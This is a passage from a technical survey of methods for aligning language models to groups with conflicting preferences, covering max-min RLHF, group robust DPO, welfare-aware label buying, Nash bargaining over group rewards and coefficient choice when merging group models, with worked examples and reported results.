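| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Max-min with the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

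Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. For mathematics with a 5% minority, it doubled the minority's score and raised its win rate from 5% to 25% against a policy trained on the true rewards. MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%, where the minority had enough data of its own and the shared traits may have restricted its reward model too much. The MaxMin scores also vary irregularly, and are better at 1% than at 5%, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gaps.

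In the extended version of the work, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report that the majority's average score for reviews also rose, from 0.445 to 0.693 with a 1% minority. But its win rate against the policy trained on the true rewards fell at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10%.

A third test, on dialogue, had a majority that cared mainly about harmlessness and a minority that cared only about helpfulness. The majority had the lower score under both methods. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. By the max-min rule, this is a worse result, because the worst-off group's score fell. A method designed around sparse minorities can therefore help the smallest group at the expense of the worst-off group.

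A developer can also collect more comparisons from groups that have too few. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget for human feedback among groups when the developer has stated whose welfare should take priority.

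## Group Robust Preference Optimization: raising the weight of badly served groups

Max-min training on learned rewards can serve the wrong group if one reward model has an arbitrary offset. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training directly on comparisons, as DPO does, and giving more weight to groups whose choices the policy predicts badly.

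Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation. In that algorithm, a group is a set of responses sampled for one prompt. *BiasGRPO* (2026), for example, reports better results with groups of eight responses than with groups of two. The survey *RLHF* (2025) avoids the confusion by calling Ramesh and colleagues' method GR-DPO.

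### The worst-group loss

Suppose a member of group g preferred response y_w to response y_l. The DPO loss for this comparison is

ℓ = −log σ(βh), where h = log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))

Here βh is the reward gap implied by the policy, and σ(βh) is the implied probability that the person prefers y_w. The loss is 0.05 when this probability is 95%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 3.0 when it is 5%. If L_g(π) is the average loss over group g's comparisons, GR-DPO looks for the policy that minimises

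max(L₁(π), …, L_K(π))

The loss depends only on reward gaps, so adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change it. But the loss measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how much the group likes the policy's responses.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or number to each prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently. They prove that if the policy could be any distribution, the max-min version of KL-penalised training would have the same solution as the ordinary version, because every group would get its own best policy. The groups therefore compete only because they share the parameters of one network.

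The conflict between groups is harder to resolve when the model is not given the user's group. In the 70/30 example, a policy that receives the group label can give each group mostly the response it prefers. Without the label, if the reference model gives each response half the time, worst-group training leaves it unchanged. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, and moving towards either response raises the loss of the group that prefers the other.

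### Two alternating updates

The largest of several losses equals the highest weighted average α₁L₁ + … + α_K L_K that any set of weights can produce, if the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Training is therefore a game in which one player chooses weights to raise the loss and the other changes the policy to lower it. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the pooled data and compute its loss ℓ. Let g be its group and s_g that group's share of the data.
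2. Multiply α_g by exp(ηℓ/s_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Change the policy to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to α_g/s_g.

Suppose a large group supplies 80% of the comparisons and a small group 20%. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.1. The large group's comparisons have a loss of 0.4 and the small group's a loss of 0.9.

| Round | Group drawn | Multiplier | Large group's weight | Small group's weight | Scale of the policy step |
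|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | exp(0.05) = 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Small | exp(0.45) = 1.57 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.99 |
| 3 | Large | exp(0.05) = 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Ordinary DPO would use a scale of 1 in every round. The small group's weight rises sharply when one of its comparisons is drawn and falls slightly in other rounds. Over five typical rounds, four for the large group and one for the small, the small group's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56. Dividing by s_g cancels the effect of being drawn less often, so this rise comes entirely from the difference in losses.

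The weights depend on all past losses, so the small group would keep its extra weight if the two losses became equal. It would lose that extra weight only if the large group's loss became higher.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that averaging the policy's parameters over T training rounds gives a policy whose expected worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable by at most C/√T. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. C grows as the smallest group's share of the data shrinks, so the same bound takes 20 times as many rounds when that share is 1% as when it is 20%. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is when the developer trains only the network's last layer but generally not when they train the whole network.

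### Few examples, unusual preferences or noisy labels

A group can have a high loss because it supplied few comparisons and so had little effect on the policy in ordinary training. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. In the 80/20 example, it would use fixed scales of 0.625 and 2.5, so both groups would have the same total influence. But it adds no information, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that worst-group training can produce a low training loss for a minority and still generalise poorly. Once a network has memorised a small group's comparisons, its training loss on them is no longer high, so loss-based weights stop rising even if the network answers the group's new questions badly.

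A group may also have plenty of data but unusual preferences that the starting model predicts badly. Importance sampling doesn't help such a group if it is as large as the others, and reduces its influence if it is larger. Loss-based weights are most useful in this case, because more training on the group's comparisons can lower its loss.

Extra weight can do harm if a group's labels are noisy, as it can in max-min training. Suppose members of one group agree on the better response 95% of the time, while another group splits 60–40. Even if the policy predicts these frequencies perfectly, the average loss is 0.20 for the first group and 0.67 for the second. Once the second group's loss reaches 0.67, it can't fall further, but GR-DPO will still treat that group as worse served until the policy's implied probability for the first group's preferred response drops to 51%.

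*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates the problem in image and toy classification tasks. The toy task had two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one of the larger groups and left the smallest group clean. Worst-group training then used only the noisy group.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently uncertain and that collecting more comparisons is unlikely to resolve this. A developer can instead compare groups by regret, defined here as a group's loss minus its lowest achievable loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) does this for prediction tasks in which the groups have different information. In the example above, the first group's regret at 51% is 0.47 and the second group's is zero, so the first group would get the extra weight.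 Estimating the lowest achievable loss requires training a model for each group, which makes the method less simple.

A model trained only on the group's data also helps to identify the cause. If it predicts the group's new choices well, the group has unusual preferences. If it fits the training data well but predicts new choices badly, the group probably has too few examples. If it does badly on both, the labels are probably noisy.

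*RE-PO* (2025) takes the opposite approach to disagreement. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On MultiPref, a dataset with real disagreement between annotators, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%. The method rated most annotators as reliable and discounted the rest. If some of those it discounted hold a consistent minority view, it reduces the influence of the people GR-DPO is meant to protect, and a single overall win rate would not show this.

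### Simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on two simulated groups that chose between eight responses. Each run used 300 comparisons, and they repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They used both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose worst-group version is called GR-IPO. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, (h − 1/(2β))², which discourages the policy from becoming certain of every choice in the data.

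The researchers varied the groups' sizes and the kinds of responses their members compared. Responses with similar rewards are harder to tell apart, so the preferences of a group that compared such responses could be harder to learn.

| Difference between the groups | Result for the worse-served group |
|---|---|
| Size only, 20% against 80% | Loss-based weights did slightly better than importance sampling |
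| Difficulty only | Importance sampling had no effect; loss-based weights reduced the loss |
| Size and difficulty | Loss-based weights did clearly better than importance sampling |

With one alternative set of features, GR-IPO matched but did not beat importance sampling when the groups differed only in size. When the groups differed in difficulty, GR-IPO overfitted. Its worst-group loss was lower than ordinary IPO's, but the responses it ranked highest gave the worse-served group less reward than IPO's did. GR-DPO did not overfit this way.

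The simulated annotators always preferred the response with the higher reward, so the experiments did not test noisy labels. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

### Five countries in an opinion survey

The second test used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The groups were Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on each country's most popular answers. They then trained it further with IPO or GR-IPO, treating the most popular answer as preferred to another answer drawn at random.

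Across five seeds, GR-IPO produced a lower loss and higher accuracy than IPO for the worst-served country. It raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy before this training, and lowered those of groups 1, 3 and 4. If the groups are numbered in the order the researchers list the countries, the badly served groups were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain its poor result. Importance sampling would have cut its total weight from 28% to 20%.

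The better-served groups gave up training weight, and the gap in loss between group 1, the best served, and group 5, the worst served, became smaller. This is not necessarily all gain, because the gap can also narrow if the best-served group gets worse. To limit such losses, Ramesh and colleagues propose combining fixed weights μ_g with the loss-based ones:

(1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g

With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = 0.5, no group's weight can fall below 0.1. The developer still has to choose χ, and the paper leaves open how.

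The survey test is also easier than aligning a public chatbot. Each prompt named the country, so the model could give each country a different answer and never had to compromise between them. For each question, the test also treated a country's most common answer as its single preferred one. This hid disagreement within the country, because an answer chosen by 40% of people counted the same as one chosen by 90%.

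### Choosing whose labels to buy

Loss-based weights can only change how much existing comparisons count in training. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, try to protect badly served people earlier, when the developer decides whose preferences to ask about. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), assumes that an AI model predicts everyone's preferences from written profiles and that the developer can replace only some of these predictions with human labels.

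Person i's supervision utility U_i is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A purchased label has no error. WAPA chooses which labels to buy by maximising

w₁(U₁ + ε)^ρ/ρ + … + w_N(U_N + ε)^ρ/ρ

with logarithms in place of powers when ρ = 0. The developer sets two main parameters:

- γ is the priority for a named group. Its members get γ times as much weight w_i as other people.
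- ρ is the aversion to inequality, and works like p in the power mean. At ρ = 1 the objective is a weighted sum, and lower values favour people whose labels are poor.

The constant ε, usually 0.5, keeps the powers finite. With ρ = −5, a small improvement for someone with a utility of 0.75 counts 1.59 times as much as the same improvement for someone with 0.85. Setting γ = 2 doubles the weight of the named group's members, regardless of how well the labels already represent them.

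The developer cannot know a prediction's error before buying the label, so WAPA estimates it from three other models. If the base model gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred and the others average 30%, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If the others also average 90%, it is 0.09. The developer repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in the objective and updates that person's utility.

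Ding and colleagues proved four main results:

- Maximising average utility can leave a group below a minimum standard even when the budget could meet every group's standard.
- If the budget can meet every standard, some set of group weights makes an allocation that does so optimal at ρ = 1.
- If a single allocation is best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative ρ selects it whatever the weights, so γ no longer matters.
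- Buying one label at a time exactly maximises the estimated objective. This does not guarantee the best true outcome, because the estimates may be wrong.

The main experiments used Roleplay, a dataset of invented people from several regions. The named group was a random tenth of these people. The table shows supervision utility for the African collection as a percentage.

| Labels bought | Average person | Worst-served tenth | Named group |
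|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.87 | 77.05 | 80.96 |
| 20%, at random | 85.53 | 81.81 | 84.87 |
| 20%, WAPA with γ = 1, ρ = 1 | 90.38 | 87.53 | 90.39 |
| 20%, WAPA with γ = 2, ρ = −5 | 90.24 | 87.11 | 94.43 |

The worst-served tenth lost 0.42 points when the named group was prioritised, and lost more without aversion to inequality. Across the four main collections, doubling γ at ρ = 1 raised the named group's utility by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the labels. Lowering ρ to −5 then returned 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-served tenth.

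Giving fixed priority to the people with the worst initial labels did not solve this, because it can create a new worst-off group. The prioritized people's utility rose by more than 3 points, but the utility of whoever ended up in the worst-served tenth fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Ding and colleagues also simulated buying labels from 3,130 real respondents to US opinion surveys. In this simulation, moving from γ = 1, ρ = 1 to γ = 2, ρ = −5 raised the worst-served tenth by 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered the average by 0.4 to 0.5 points. They did not train a model on these data.

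### From better labels to a better model

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the Roleplay labels with DPO and tested how well it predicted preferences in new comparisons. Training entirely on the dataset's own labels beat training entirely on AI-generated labels by an average of only 1.4 to 1.9 points. With γ = 2 and ρ = −5, WAPA recovered 75–86% of this gap by buying 20% of the labels, while buying the same number at random recovered about 40%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was above 6 points in the two collections tested, and WAPA recovered 29–33% of it.

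In these experiments, a model generated the Roleplay preferences used as "human" labels. The percentages therefore measure how well WAPA recovers that model's account of what invented people want. Thirteen human raters judged some of the trained models' free responses, but they rated how well each response suited a supplied profile, not whether they liked it themselves.

The choice of welfare parameters had little effect after training. Ding and colleagues tried four combinations of γ and ρ on two collections, and the scores for the average person, the worst-served tenth and the named group each varied by at most 0.13 points. At ρ = 1, doubling γ lowered the named group's score by 0.10 points in both collections, although the group had received far more of the purchased labels.

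## Multi-party RLHF: Nash bargaining over group rewards

Weighting groups by their losses avoids comparing their rewards but ignores how much each group likes the responses. The Nash bargaining rule accounts for how much they like them without needing a common unit for the groups' rewards. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, showed how to apply the rule to rewards learned from preference comparisons. Their results are all theorems, and they did not train a language model.

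The paper's motivating example has two equally sized groups and three responses. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. C is a compromise, taken here to be worth 0.7 to both groups. If annotators always choose the response they value more, every pair splits 50–50, so a pooled reward model scores all three responses equally. A policy that picks among them at random then gives each group 0.57 on average, whereas always giving C would provide 0.7.

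The example depends on annotators never making a noisy choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which the paper uses to fit rewards, C beats each of A and B about 55% of the time, so the pooled model ranks it first. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with two equal groups, the pooled majority always favours the response with the higher total reward. Pooling can go wrong when there are more than two groups or when the groups are unequal, as in the 70/30 example.

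### Multiplying the gains

The method has four steps:

1. Fit a reward function for each group.
2. Find the range of reward functions that are plausible given each group's comparisons.
3. For each candidate policy, compute the lowest Nash product that any plausible rewards would give.
4. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

For prompt x and response y, the product is

(r₁(x, y) − d₁(x)) × … × (rₙ(x, y) − dₙ(x))

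where d_i(x) is the reward of the response to x that group i likes least. Zhong and colleagues also allow d_i to be the reward from a reference policy. Their leximin version maximises the smallest gain, and their utilitarian version adds up the rewards without subtracting d_i.

The policy gives one fixed response to each prompt. In the three-response example, C's product is 0.49 and the others' are zero. But in the 70/30 example, each response is one group's worst, so both products are zero and the rule can't choose between them.

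Letting the policy mix responses solves this. If it gives A with probability p, the majority's average gain is p and the minority's is 5(1 − p). The product of these gains is highest at p = 0.5, regardless of the size of the minority's stake or population. Using the population shares as exponents would raise p to 0.7, the same probability as drawing an annotator at random and following their preference.

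### Choosing the disagreement point

Annotator groups have no real fallback if bargaining fails, because they cannot walk away from a language model as countries can from a treaty negotiation. The developer therefore has to decide what each group is entitled to before bargaining begins.

The table applies different disagreement points to the three-response example. The policy can mix responses, and there is no KL penalty.

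| Disagreement point | Selected policy | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst response | C always | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A random choice among the responses | C always | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A reference model that gives A 80% and B 20% of the time | A 52%, C 48% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Zero, after adding 2 to all of group 1's rewards | B 76%, C 24% | 0.17 | 0.93 |

The rewards in the last two columns use the original scale.

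Under the reference model, group 1 starts with a reward of 0.8 and group 2 with 0.2, and Nash bargaining lets neither group fall below its starting point. This gives group 1 an advantage in the bargaining. If the reference model favours a group only because its training text did, it is hard to see why the group should be entitled to keep that advantage.

The main argument for this choice is that alignment then makes no group worse off. It is also practical, because a developer can estimate each group's starting reward by sampling from the model. But the rule can leave the model unchanged, as in the 70/30 example, where any change from the reference model helps one group and hurts the other. A KL penalty would also pull the policy towards the reference model, so that model's behaviour would influence the result in two ways.

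Using each group's **worst response** as the disagreement point removes the reference model's influence but makes the result depend on responses nobody would choose. Suppose we add a response D worth −2 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Group 1's disagreement value drops to −2, so any other response counts as a large gain for it. Adding D changes the selected policy to 76% B and 24% C (last row of the table), even though the policy never uses D. Group 1 would do better if it hid how much it disliked D.

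A language model's possible responses include every string of text, and the worst of them are probably unlike anything in the comparison data. Reward models are least reliable on such text, so a developer would need to choose a limited list of candidates.

A random policy averages over the responses, which reduces the effect of a single bad one. With D included, the rule selects a mix of 90% C and 10% B, giving group 1 a reward of 0.63 and group 2 a reward of 0.73. The list of candidates still matters, because a model that generated words at random would produce gibberish.

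A fixed zero is the simplest choice, but it is as arbitrary here as in max-min training. Adding 2 to group 1's rewards makes that group look well served, so the rule shifts towards group 2.

The first three disagreement points are computed from each group's own rewards. Multiplying a group's rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes its disagreement point in the same way, so the selected policy stays the same. If the disagreement point is fixed at zero, multiplying the rewards still doesn't affect the policy, but adding a constant can. If it is fixed at any other number, either operation can change the policy.

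### Learning the rewards

Zhong and colleagues assume, as SharedRep-RLHF does, that the groups' rewards combine d known features into r shared traits, where r is much smaller than d.

If each of M groups supplies n comparisons, the squared error of a group's reward estimate is at most about

r²/n + d r² log d/(Mn)

apart from constants and a small term. Learning each group's reward separately would give about d/n. With 1,000 features, three traits and 500 groups, sharing reduces the bound from 1,000/n to 133/n. With ten groups, it would increase the bound to more than 6,000/n.

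Sharing therefore helps most when there are many groups, for example when each annotator counts as a group. But the theorem requires n to be much larger than d, so every annotator would have to make thousands of comparisons. It also assumes that every group supplies the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't cover a minority with little data.

Pessimism protects against errors in the estimates. Suppose one response has an estimated gain of 0.8 for each of two groups, with a margin of error of 0.3, while another has a gain of 0.7 with a margin of 0.05. The first has the higher estimated product, 0.64 against 0.49. But if each gain is taken at the low end of its range, the products are 0.25 and 0.42, so the pessimistic method selects the second.

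Under the same assumptions, the learned policy's Nash product falls short of the best possible by at most M times the typical reward error, times a factor for how well the comparisons cover the relevant responses. For the Nash and leximin rules, the relevant responses include each group's worst ones. For the utilitarian rule, the comparisons need to cover only the responses its best policy would give. Zhong and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid a shortfall proportional to M/√n.

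These bounds are of little use when there are many groups. If ten groups each have a gain of 0.5, the product of their gains is about 0.001, so a small error can be larger than the quantity the method maximises. If gains can exceed 1, the proof's constant also grows exponentially with the number of groups.

### Efficiency and fairness

The learned policy is approximately Pareto-optimal on each prompt, meaning that no other response can raise one group's gain by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. This percentage shrinks as the data grow, but the guarantee is weak if any group's gain is close to zero.

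Efficiency on each prompt does not guarantee efficiency overall. Suppose that on one prompt, response X gives two groups gains of 1 and 0.1, while Y gives them 0.4 each. The product of the gains is 0.10 for X and 0.16 for Y, so the rule selects Y. If a second prompt has the same options with the groups reversed, the rule selects Y again and each group averages 0.4. Each would average 0.55 if X were chosen both times. Maximizing the product of the groups' average gains over all prompts would select X both times.

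The fairness result is that narrowing the gap between two groups' gains, while keeping their total the same, will not noticeably reduce the product of the gains. This holds for any positive gains. For example, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The result therefore describes the rule and gives no evidence about how fairly the learned policy treats the groups.

A stronger guarantee applies when the policy can mix responses. Let u_i* be group i's gain at the Nash optimum and u_i its gain under another policy that leaves no group below its disagreement value. Moving slightly towards that policy cannot raise the product, which implies

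u₁/u₁* + … + uₙ/uₙ* ≤ n

Each group therefore gets at least 1/n of the largest gain it could have had. In the example with the biased reference model, group 2 could have gained at most 0.27 without pushing group 1 below 0.8, and it gains half of that, 0.13. The guarantee limits how unequally the rule divides the gains, but it does not correct inequality already present in the reference model.

### When choices do not fit a reward function

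Zhong and colleagues also consider annotators whose choices may form cycles, which no reward function can explain. They record how often each group prefers one response to another and average these frequencies across groups. They then look for the same equilibrium as NLHF and call it the von Neumann winner.

To allow for limited data, the method subtracts a margin from each average preference before finding the equilibrium. The group with the fewest comparisons of a pair determines the size of the margin.

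With enough data, the result is close to the true equilibrium. If each group's preferences are consistent, the policy also rarely gives a response that every group likes less than some other response. Halving the bound on this probability takes 16 times as many comparisons. The consistency condition is necessary because if everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time, so everyone likes whichever response it gives less than some other one.

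This part of the theory averages the groups' preferences instead of using Nash bargaining, because without rewards there are no gains to multiply and no disagreement point. It gives groups equal weight, but otherwise protects a minority with strong preferences no more than NLHF does.

### From the minimum to the maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different family of rules, which combines n rewards for the same response as

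(1/α) · log((exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ))/n)

This approaches the minimum as α goes to −∞ and the maximum as α goes to +∞. At α = 0 it is defined as the ordinary average. Differentiating the formula shows that group i's weight is proportional to exp(αr_i). At α = −1, a group whose reward is one unit lower than another's therefore gets 2.7 times the weight.

In the earlier choice between rewards of 0.10 and 0.20 and rewards of 0.09 and 0.90, max-min selects the first pair, but Park and colleagues' rule selects the second unless α is below about −17. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the threshold would be about −1.7, so a developer can't interpret α without knowing the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to every group's rewards doesn't affect the choice, but adding it to only one group's rewards can.

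Park and colleagues also propose asking annotators for probabilities, such as 60% on one answer and 40% on another, instead of a single choice. At α = 0, their method takes the geometric mean of the annotators' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same formula as an equally weighted log-linear merge.

Their experiments on Reddit summaries tested whether personalised reward models could predict five workers' choices. For the aggregation rules, they combined rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence at five values of α and showed sample outputs. They did not combine the preferences of different annotator groups.

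### Paying for honest reports

Rules that protect the worst-off also give individuals more power to manipulate the result. In an example from Park and colleagues, one annotator puts 60% on the first answer and 40% on the second, while all the others put 20% on the first and 80% on the second. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the first annotator instead reports 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, the split that annotator wanted, no matter how many other annotators there are.

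Under their remedy, the system chooses the result with the smallest total distance from the reported opinions. Each annotator then pays the amount by which their own report increased the others' total distance from the result.

Honest reporting is then the annotator's best strategy, because it makes the system minimise everyone's total distance. The annotator's own distance plus the payment equals that total distance minus an amount they cannot influence.

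The proof assumes that annotators care about distance in the way the formula specifies and value it in the same units as money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes or a company could build them into annotators' pay. They did not test the mechanism with people.

### Groups that want different rules

Groups may also disagree about how to balance the same qualities. One might accept a less helpful answer if it is much safer, while another might want neither quality to fall below a minimum. In *Projection Optimization*, each group has its own weights on the qualities, its own exponent p for a power mean, and a threshold that the mean must reach. The score combinations that meet the threshold form the group's target set.

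The method looks for a policy whose scores come as close as possible to satisfying every group. In each round, it finds the point nearest to the current scores in the region where the groups' target sets overlap, and the direction to that point gives the weights for the next weighted sum. If the current scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and the target is at least 0.6 on both, the next round puts all the weight on the second score. Another version minimises a combination of the distances to each group's target set.

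Each round maximises only a weighted sum, so the developer can average the logits of existing models instead of training a new one. But power means require non-negative rewards, and their results depend on where zero is set. Because comparisons give only the differences between rewards, the theory sets zero by assuming that a baseline policy earns the same average reward on every quality. This choice can affect the result much as a disagreement point does.

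The experiments used LLaMA-2 7B and two invented groups with different target sets. Across ten settings, the method came closer than a variant of max-min RLHF to satisfying both groups in seven. In five of these settings, the second group asked only for non-negative scores on harmlessness and helpfulness. It seems to have had little effect there, since the distances were almost identical to those for the first group alone.

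In a separate comparison under the max-min rule, the lower of the method's two scores was 0.03 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with −0.14 for max-min RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF did slightly better, with a lower score of 1.15 compared with the method's 1.10.

### Tests on language models

Most of the case for Nash bargaining in RLHF is theoretical. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues ran an early experiment comparing welfare rules in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that people with different opinions could agree on, and used welfare functions to rank candidate statements. Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or minimum agreement in people's ratings.

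Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the particular data. They also object that the experiment did not set a proper zero for each person. Another possible reason is that the statements were already attempts at consensus. If the same statement pleases both the average participant and the strongest dissenter, every rule will select it.

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, used a Nash term to train a language model. They wanted a personalised assistant to adapt its style to different social groups without giving some groups less accurate answers. Their objective is the average over groups of

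R_i + λ · log(R_i + ε)

where R_i is the group's total reward and ε is a small constant. The reward combines accuracy and style, with a penalty when a group's accuracy differs from the average. The logarithm is the Nash part, with a disagreement point of almost exactly zero, and the first term is utilitarian. The combination is not scale-invariant, because multiplying one group's rewards increases its influence on the first term. The penalty can also make a reward negative, in which case the logarithm may be undefined.

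The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on simulated conversations with AI-generated personas from 75 social groups. The table shows percentage accuracy on StereoSet, which tests social bias, and MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge.

| Model | StereoSet, average | StereoSet, worst group | MMLU-Pro, average | MMLU-Pro, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7 | 21.7 | 76.7 | 71.4 |
| TriAlign without the Nash term | 70.8 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 71.3 |
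| TriAlign | 78.8 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 |

Adding the Nash term raised the worst group's accuracy by 16 points on StereoSet and 9 points on MMLU-Pro, and the average also rose. The training procedure fine-tunes the model on recorded responses and gives more weight to those with higher rewards, so a group whose responses all score badly has less influence. The Nash term may help mainly by filtering out responses with rewards near zero, rather than by giving badly served groups more weight.

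The questions also had correct answers, so one group could get an accurate answer without another getting a worse one. The results show that accuracy can improve for every group with a Nash term, but not how the term would divide gains between annotators who want opposite responses.

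## Merging with coefficients set by max-min or Nash bargaining

Once each group has its own model, a developer can apply max-min or Nash bargaining when choosing the merge coefficients, instead of building either rule into training.

*SLIM* (2026), a method for merging specialist models, searches for the coefficients that maximise a target metric. In its experiments, the metric is the plain average of scores across several domains. If the scores came from annotator groups instead of domains, maximising their average would be the utilitarian rule. Replacing the average with the lowest group's score would give a max-min merge, and replacing it with the product of the groups' gains would give a Nash merge.

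*SLIM* tests merges at regularly spaced coefficients. Its coarser design needs six merges for three models and 36 for eight. A developer who measured every group's reward for each merge could compare all three rules without further training. The derivations below give more direct ways to find the coefficients.

### Deriving the max-min coefficients

With the usual KL penalty, the max-min rule looks for the policy that achieves

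max over π of min over i of E[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As with the worst-group loss in GR-DPO, we can replace the minimum over groups with a minimum over coefficients λ that are non-negative and sum to one:

max over π of min over λ of E[λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The objective is linear in λ and concave in π, so Sion's minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed λ, the maximum over policies is now ordinary preference training on a mixed reward, with the solution

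π_λ ∝ π_ref · exp((λ₁r₁ + … + λₙrₙ)/β)

The value of the objective at this solution is β times the average of log Z(x, λ), where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The max-min coefficients λ* minimise this value. Its derivative with respect to λ_i is group i's average reward under π_λ, so minimising the value shifts weight from groups with high average rewards to groups with low ones. At the minimum, all groups with positive coefficients have the same average reward, and any group with a coefficient of zero has an average reward at least as high.

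If each group model is the exact optimum for its group, π_λ is also the weighted product π₁^λ₁ × … × πₙ^λₙ. A max-min policy is therefore this product with the worst-case coefficients.

*Projection Optimization* points out that this product formula fails for non-linear rules such as power means. That is true when the developer combines the groups' rewards for each response before training. Here the max-min and Nash rules apply to each group's average reward over all responses, so the best policy still maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, and only the weights are unknown.

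### Finding the coefficients after training

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) turned this derivation into Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for combining trained models. MPO first replaces each group's reward with β log(π_i/π_ref), which requires only the group's model and the reference model.

This normalisation changes the welfare rule. Under the new rewards, each group's own model π_i has a penalised reward of zero, and any other policy π has −β · KL(π ‖ π_i). MPO therefore minimises the largest shortfall from a group's own best policy, which is the regret version of max-min, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares the rewards directly.

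In the 70/30 example, the majority prefers A by 1 and the minority prefers B by 5. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response half the time, the choice of zero has a large effect on the max-min coefficients:

| Where each group's reward is zero | Majority's coefficient | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Its worst response | 1.00 | 73% |
| The reference model's average | 0.83 | 50% |
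| Its favourite response | 0.57 | 17% |
| MPO's normalisation | 0.62 | 22% |

Wang and colleagues' normalisation gives the groups' rewards a common zero but not a common unit, although they describe it as putting the rewards on a shared scale. Each group model's probabilities must sum to one, so no group's reward can be lower than another's for every response. But multiplying a group's rewards by ten still moves its model further from the reference model and changes the coefficients.

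The rule also gives influence to groups with nothing at stake. Suppose one group prefers A by 1 and another is indifferent. The indifferent group's model is the reference model, so MPO chooses a policy about halfway between the two models, which gives A 62% of the time. The first group's model would give A 73% of the time, which would make no difference to the indifferent group.

MPO finds the coefficients as follows:

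1. Start with equal coefficients.
2. Draw a prompt and sample responses to it from the reference model.
3. Compute each group model's probability of giving each response, and use these to estimate v_k, the average of log(π_k/π_ref) under the current mixture.
4. Multiply each coefficient by exp(−ηv_k), where η is a step size, and rescale the coefficients to sum to one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then average the coefficients over all rounds.

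In the 70/30 example, equal coefficients give the majority an average of −0.50 and the minority 0.09. With the researchers' step size of 0.02, the majority's coefficient rises from 0.500 to 0.503 in the first round. It then keeps rising towards 0.62, where both groups average −0.40.

Wang and colleagues proved that the expected error in the objective is the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds and the other inversely proportional to the number of responses per prompt, which was 40 in their experiments. Their printed algorithm omits a division by π_ref that the derivation requires. Without that division, the method would give too much weight to responses that the reference model often produces.

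### MPO's experiments

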